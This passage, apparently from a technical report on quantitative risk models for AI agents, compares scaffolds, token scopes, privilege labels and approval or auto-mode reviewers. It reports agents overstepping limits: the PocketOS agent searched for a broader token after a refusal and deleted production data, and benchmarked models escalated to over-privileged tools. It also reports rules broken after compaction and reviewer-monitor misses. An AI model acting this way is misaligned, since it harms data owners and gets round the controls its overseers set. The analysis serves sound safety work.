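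An example with invented numbers separates the chance of an error from its cost. Suppose an agent does $N$ tasks a year and makes a wrong deletion with probability $p$ on each. If a share $q_i$ of these deletions hits target $i$ and causes a loss of $L_i$, then

$$\text{expected loss per year} = N \times p \times \sum_i q_i L_i$$

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year and makes one wrong deletion among them on average. There is a 30% chance that the deletion targets the production database, which would cost $200,000 to lose, and a 70% chance that it targets a staging copy, which would cost $1,000 to rebuild. If the agent's token covers the whole account, the expected annual loss is 0.3 × $200,000 + 0.7 × $1,000, or $60,700.

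With the same agent and error rate, a mistaken deletion in production might cost $10,000 in downtime if the provider lets users undo it. If the token works only in staging, the provider refuses production deletions, so they cost nothing. But the narrow token also blocks legitimate work. This example assumes that 5% of tasks need production access and that a person spends $40 worth of time on each.

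| Configuration | Largest single loss | Expected loss from deletions | Cost of blocked work | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token | $200,000 | $60,700 | $0 | $60,700 |
| Account-wide token, deletions can be undone | $10,000 | $3,700 | $0 | $3,700 |
| Staging-only token | $1,000 | $700 | $2,000 | $2,700 |

The staging-only token cuts the expected loss from deletions by a factor of 87, although the agent is wrong just as often. Halving the error rate with the account-wide token would still leave an expected loss of $30,350. A risk model may therefore need separate factors for the probability of an error and its consequences.

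The calculation assumes that an agent stops when the provider refuses its request, but PocketOS's agent searched for another token. If the agent in the example found an account-wide token after one refusal in ten, it would delete the production database in 3% of its errors, and the expected loss from deletions would rise from $700 to $6,700. Narrowing one token's permissions therefore helps much less if a broader token remains in a file the agent can read.

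### Choosing more privilege than a task needs

The usual remedy is what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task requires. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But an agent that needs varied permissions over a day's work will often hold more than its current task requires, and then the risk also depends on which tools it chooses to use.

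*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests that choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives an agent six tools and five turns to complete a task. Any one of the tools can complete it, but three are standard tools and three have higher privileges than the task needs. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the company's database, bypassing its checks. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call works.

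All 11 models sometimes used a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones. The rate ranged from 2.6% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 30% for six of the models.

These rates depend heavily on the injected errors. GPT-5.2 escalated too early in 53 scenarios, but it chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5. It escalated after one standard tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. In a later test without errors, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% with them. The finding that six of 11 models exceed 30% therefore applies to agents whose tools have just failed. An agent whose tools mostly work should escalate too early far less often.

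Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce early escalation. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, both became much more likely to refuse, but the rate of early escalation fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training that directly targeted least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

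### Labels that show each tool's privilege

An easier remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label to every tool description in ToolPrivBench. The label gave the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. For example, the standard tool for changing an employee's manager was labelled "write, cost 3/10", and the one that wrote directly to the database was labelled "administer, cost 8/10".

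They ran eight models in October 2026 under four conditions: with the labels, with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, with both, and with neither. The table shows the five larger models. An early escalation means using a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones, and a safe completion means finishing the task without using any high-privilege tool.

| Model | Early escalation: neither | Labels | Both | Safe completion: neither | Labels | Both |
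|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels alone reduced early escalation by half or more in the first four models, but safe completions hardly rose except with Kimi K2.5. On an article-publishing task, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried each of the three standard tools once and then used the same high-privilege tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

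The benchmark's main measure doesn't count the second of these runs as over-privileged, because the agent had tried every standard tool. The measure can leave out many runs like it. Without labels or the instruction, Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

The content of the labels seems to matter. When each description gave the tool's typical response time instead, early escalation fell by at most 0.2 points in any model, and it rose from 18.6% to 30.7% in DeepSeek-v3.2. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, randomizing 30% of the label values preserved most of the benefit. Someone who controls a tool could still mislabel it on purpose, so the labels need to come from a source the tool's developer can't alter.

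The instruction was often the more useful part. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced more safe completions (68.9% and 30.0%, respectively) than the combination. Claude's figures were low because it typically tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which the test counts as an unfinished task. A user might prefer that to unnecessary use of administrator access.

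One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 82.0% of the tasks without labels but only 45.2% with them. With labels, it often failed because it called tools that didn't exist. Its early-escalation rate without labels was 12.9%, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 55.9% for a model of the same name on the same scenarios. The two studies differed in the order of the tools and in how they ran the models, so a published rate for one model on one benchmark may not apply to another setup.

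### Permissions set for each task

Labels and instructions leave the agent free to use any tool it has. Another approach removes unneeded permissions before the agent starts a task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict from a task description which of 15 permissions the task requires. Noyan tested the model on 100 tasks from an invented company with six departments.

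Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points for risk, 31 in all, and measured what share of these points each method removed from an agent that would otherwise hold every permission. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9%. Adding the predictions for each task raised this to 84.4%.

The drawback was that 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have to ask a person for it or fail. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and grant few unnecessary ones. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested as an alternative, withheld a needed permission from 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones to 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the small model at the same settings.

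The 84.4% also measures exposure rather than harm. It includes permissions the system wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. No agent carried out the tasks, so the study doesn't show how often one would have misused the permissions. At a blocking rate of 23%, the staging-only token in the earlier example would cost $9,200 a year in blocked work instead of $2,000. The account-wide token with an undo period would then be cheaper, at $3,700, though its largest single loss would still be ten times as high.

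Rules that barred an agent from holding certain permissions together were even cruder. One rule removed web access from an agent that could read an uploaded file, because an agent with both permissions could leak data. Used without the task predictions, such rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Almost none of the blocked tasks would have used both permissions.

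A check that runs only when the agent tries to use the second permission could avoid most of these blocks. Noyan proposes such a check but didn't test it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that systems should authorize each tool call separately instead of relying on one broad credential.

### How often people approve

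Many scaffolds ask the user for approval before a risky action. In Anthropic's earlier figures, Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them, so they do read some requests closely. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of carelessness. The researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

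If those rates held in practice, asking for approval would cut the number of dangerous commands that run by a factor of only 1.16. However, the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database was at stake.

Anthropic ran the comparison to support auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve them. It blocked 89% of the same planted commands, reducing the number that got through by a factor of about 9.

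In an earlier, less favorable test on real mistakes, the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

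Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Approval prompts can't help when users turn them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the deletion at PocketOS. If Cursor had asked, the command would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to mark it as production. A confirmation step at Railway could have named the service using the volume.

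## Scaffold effects as factors in a risk model

At PocketOS, the agent's permissions determined how much one wrong deletion could destroy. In most of the other cases, the scaffold changed how often the agent failed or what kind of mistake it made. The table compares them. Each ratio is the failure rate after the change divided by the rate before it, so a figure above 1 means more failures. Ranges show the spread across different models.

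| Change | Outcome | Size | Same direction in every model? | Mainly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell instead of SWE-agent's commands | Unsolved coding tasks | 1.09 for GPT-4 Turbo | No, some newer models do better with a shell | Probability |
| Original tool descriptions instead of rewritten ones | Unsolved tasks | 1.01 to 1.16 | Yes, four models | Probability |
| 640 tools in view instead of 15 | Wrong choice of tool | 2.9 | One model tested | Probability and error profile |
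| Pi instead of OpenCode | Unsolved coding tasks | 0.96 to 1.89 | No | Probability |
| GenericAgent instead of Hermes Agent | Unsolved coding tasks | 10 to 24 points more | Yes, three models | Probability |
| Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent | Unsolved research-code tasks | 0.38 to 1.18 | No | Probability |
| Standard harness instead of OpenAI's adapter | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% against 99.9%, not failure rates | Yes, two OpenAI models | Probability and number of moves |
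| Map-reduce instead of one direct call | Unsafe answers | 0.92 to 2.05, average 1.3 | No | Probability |
| No reviewer for the bank agent | Broken rules | 1.5 | No model did better without it | Probability |
| Partial data from a tool instead of a refusal | Wrong answers presented as fact | 2.2 | Clear in three of four | Error profile |
| Earlier and more frequent summaries | PaperBench score | 0.60 to 0.38 in one model | No, two others hardly changed | Probability |
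| Compaction before a forbidden request | Broken rules | From 0% to 30% | From no change to 59%, depending on the model | Error profile |
| Account-wide token instead of a narrow one | Loss from one wrong deletion | One incident, no rate | Not tested | Consequence |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because a wrong tool choice is a smaller unit of failure than a failed task. The direction column is more informative. Three of the four whole-scaffold swaps helped some models and hurt others, while map-reduce was the only single-part change that clearly did both. A whole scaffold bundles many changes, some of which may suit one model and not another. But several of the single-part changes were tested on only a few models, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

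### Failure rates instead of success rates

Inkling solved 84.1% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. Its success rate was therefore 8% lower in Pi, but its failure rate was 89% higher. Dividing the failure percentages for Pi by those for OpenCode gives ratios of 0.94 for GLM-5.3, 1.74 for Kimi K3 and 1.89 for Inkling. The task counts give nearly the same ratios and also allow a margin of error:

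| Model | Failures in OpenCode, out of 642 | Failures in Pi, out of 642 | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 0.63 to 1.45 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 26 | 1.73 | 1.08 to 2.79 |
| Inkling | 54 | 102 | 1.89 | 1.48 to 2.41 |

Only Inkling's increase is both large and well established. Kimi K3's ratio is almost as high, but it is based on a difference of 11 tasks. Without the failures that Dan and colleagues traced to the mismatched copy of Node, the ratio is 21 to 13, or 1.62. GLM-5.3's interval includes both a fall of a third and a rise of almost half, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect of the scaffold on that model.

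### A near-doubling that explains 0.3% of the variance

The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in that trial, even though Inkling's failures nearly doubled. The calculation for Inkling alone shows why both figures can be right. Its average failure rate across Pi and OpenCode is 12.15%. Each attempt either fails or succeeds, so the total variance is

$$0.1215 \times (1 - 0.1215) = 0.107$$

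The two scaffolds' failure rates are 7.5 percentage points apart, so each is about 3.7 points from the average. The variance between scaffolds is therefore

$$0.037^2 \approx 0.0014$$

which is 1.3% of the total. The rest comes from differences between tasks and from luck. Averaging over all three models and all three scaffolds lowers the share to 0.3%, because the other two models changed much less.

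Scaffolds explain an even smaller share of the variance when failures are rare. If one scaffold fails with a small probability $p$ and another with probability $2p$, the choice between them explains about $p/6$ of the variance. A rise from 1% to 2% explains 0.17%, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% explains 0.017%, although failures double in both cases. A small share of variance is therefore a poor reason to leave scaffolds out of a risk model, especially a model of rare accidents.

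### One multiplier or a shift in log-odds

The simplest way to represent a scaffold is with one multiplier, as in the basic formula for human error. Across the three models, failures rose from 92 in OpenCode to 150 in Pi, a factor of 1.63. This factor predicts about 38 failures for GLM-5.3 in Pi, but there were 22. An approximate test of whether one ratio could fit all three models gives p = 0.02, which is fairly good evidence against a single ratio.

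A multiplier can also push a high failure rate above 100%. A shift in log-odds avoids this. If $p$ is the failure probability in the first scaffold and $p'$ the probability in the second, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of changing scaffolds. Solving for $p'$ gives

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\delta}}$$

For any $p$ between 0 and 1, the second term in the denominator is positive, so the denominator is greater than 1 and $p'$ is less than 1. The shift multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{\delta}$, so this formula is another form of the corrected formula from human reliability analysis.

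Inkling's odds of failure rose from 54:588 to 102:540, a factor of 2.06, so $\delta$ is about 0.72. Applied to a failure rate of 60%, this shift gives 76%, while multiplying the rate by 1.89 would give 113%.

The benchmark's 51 hard tasks allow a small test of whether a scaffold effect is better modeled as a multiplier on the failure rate or as a shift in the log-odds of failure. On the other 591 tasks, Inkling failed 35 times in OpenCode and 72 times in Pi, which multiplies the failure rate by 2.06 and the odds by 2.20. On the hard tasks, it failed 19 times in OpenCode. Applying the same multiplier gives an expected 39 failures in Pi, while applying the same log-odds shift gives 29. Inkling actually failed 30 times. This favors the log-odds form where failures are common, though the evidence is from one model on a small set of tasks, partly chosen because models had failed them. When failures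 are rare, the two forms give almost the same answer.

The log-odds form still can't represent opposite effects with a single $\delta$, since map-reduce would need a positive shift for Opus 4.6 and a negative one for Gemini 3 Pro. Hardy and colleagues handle this by adding a term for each pairing of model and scaffold. With three models and three scaffolds, the formula needs five numbers without these terms (an overall level, two differences between models and two between scaffolds) and nine with them, as many as there are failure rates. With ten models and seven scaffolds, it needs 16 without them and 70 with them. The formula therefore needs fewer numbers than there are failure rates only if the pairings matter little enough to leave out, and the cases suggest that they often matter a lot.

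In Chen's tests, no model broke the rule in 189 runs with the full history, but models broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. Neither a multiplier nor a finite shift can turn zero into 30%. The true rate before compaction may not be exactly zero, and could be as high as about 1.6% if the runs were independent, but the ratio would still be at least 19. The formula given earlier for broken rules fits better because it treats the loss of a rule as a separate event.

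### Measured rates and ranges

Measuring the failure rate of each configuration requires no assumption about how models and scaffolds combine. Gringras calls testing each scaffold configuration a minimum requirement for safety evaluation, because the average effect hid large differences between models. Direct measurement would have given the right answer for each model in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 trial.

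Rare failures take many runs to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Dan and colleagues spent around $3 per task on their Claude Code and Gemini runs. At that price, 3,000 runs of one configuration would cost about $9,000, and a scaffold update could make the result out of date.

An analyst could save money by measuring the ratio on common failures and applying it to rare ones. If Pi doubled ordinary coding failures, the analyst would assume that it also doubled catastrophic deletions. None of the cases tests this assumption, and it may not hold, because a scaffold can change which errors occur without changing the success rate, as OpenHands and OpenCode did with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

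An analyst can offer only a range for the effect of an untested scaffold. Risk models already use ranges for other unknowns. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They fit a probability distribution to each answer, then repeatedly draw random values from all the distributions and calculate the risk each time. This produces a spread of possible losses instead of one figure. The scaffold's effect could be another uncertain quantity in this calculation.

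Hardy and colleagues estimate that scaffold quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.79 in log-odds. If an agent fails 20% of the time in an average scaffold, its failure rate would be roughly between 5% and 54% in 95% of scaffolds. But the estimate is very uncertain. At the bottom of its interval, the range would be 18% to 22%, and at the top, 1% to 88%. These ranges also leave out how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold.

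A range based on a few tested scaffolds can easily be too narrow. Inkling failed 54 tasks in OpenCode and 65 in mini-swe-agent. Someone who had tested only those two would have had little reason to expect the 102 failures in Pi.

### Published risk models and rules

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of existing approaches and a workshop with 22 experts. It argues that a risk model should usually cover the whole AI system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces, and not just the AI model. It also notes that Measure 3.3 of the code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define these. The measure therefore leaves open how a risk model should account for scaffolds.

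SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed quantitative models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine types of cyberattack. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the probability of each step depends on the step before it and on the AI's benchmark score, $B$:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

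This formula has no separate term for the scaffold, but $B$ already depends on one. On BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, the score for the best AI at the time came from OpenAI's o3 model running in Codex.

SaferAI's method of converting results into a capability level can make a small scaffold effect much larger. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. In Codex, o3 solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the risk model treats o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

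Suppose another scaffold had caused o3 to fail only task 41. The sum would be 72, and the capability level would drop to task 11. SaferAI had estimates of attack success for only ten of the tasks, so the risk model would have to use the hardest of those at or below that level, which is task 3. Losing one solved task out of five would move the input from task 14 to task 3. A scaffold can substantially change this model's risk estimate without being one of its factors.

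The relevant scaffold also depends on the purpose of the risk model. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities. Attackers can choose whichever scaffold works best for them, so a model of misuse should use scores from the best scaffold available. A model of accidents should use scores from the scaffold that the company has deployed.

Some risk models are too coarse for most of the effects in the table to matter. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. It estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI has too little history to support precise probabilities. If a probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, multiplying it by 1.89 moves it into the next band only about 28%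 of the time. A rise from under 2% to 30%, as in the compaction tests, is more than tenfold and would always change the band.

Rabanser and colleagues' robustness measures are closer to a measured scaffold factor. Each is an agent's success rate under tool faults, or with altered tool formats, divided by its normal success rate and capped at 1. They varied conditions within one scaffold per benchmark, so none of these ratios compares one scaffold with another.

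Applying their formula to a scaffold change would also understate the effect on failures, because the formula compares success rates, and the cap would hide any improvement.

Their safety score could be more useful, because it starts with separate estimates of how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

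Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits serious violations in 2.5%. An operator would therefore learn more from seeing frequency and severity separately than from the combined score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but serious failures.

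A search found no published AI risk model with a separate, measured factor for scaffold effects, though companies may have private ones.

### For and against a separate factor

The best argument for a separate factor is that operators can change the scaffold much more easily than they can change the model. The factor lets them compare the benefit of a change with its drawbacks, such as the extra tokens that the bank's reviewer used. Listing the scaffold separately would also help analysts remember to update their estimate when it changes. Otherwise, they might keep using a figure for Opus 4.6 from before the bug in Claude Code, because the model's name had not changed.

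However, the cases do not provide a stable number to use as the factor, because the effect of changing from OpenCode to Pi depends on the model and can be larger on some tasks than on others.

Adding a factor for the scaffold can also count its effect twice, since every agent's benchmark score already reflects the scaffold used in the test. Murray and colleagues advise against including a step in a risk model if an earlier step already covers the same failure. They also avoid splitting a step when there is good data on the overall result but not on the mechanisms behind it. This is often the case for agents, because a company can measure how often its agent fails much more easily than it can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

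Each extra factor also makes a risk model harder to fit. Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of possible pairwise correlations grows with the square of the number of factors. Five factors have ten pairs, and a sixth adds five more. A scaffold factor would probably correlate with the model factor, because developers train some models to work in particular scaffolds.

When a company can test an agent in its real setup, these objections seem stronger than the case for a separate factor. But many companies start from a published score and then use a different scaffold. For them, the factor can be defined as the failure rate in their own scaffold divided by the failure rate in the scaffold used to produce the score. It equals 1 when the two scaffolds are the same, so it doesn't count anything twice.

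The main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, for instance, list Inkling only in mini-swe-agent, where it failed 65 tasks. To estimate its failures in another scaffold, a company would multiply that count by 1.57 for Pi or 0.83 for OpenCode. These factors are available only because Dan and colleagues ran Inkling in all three scaffolds. For any other scaffold, the company would have to run its own test or use a wide range for the factor.
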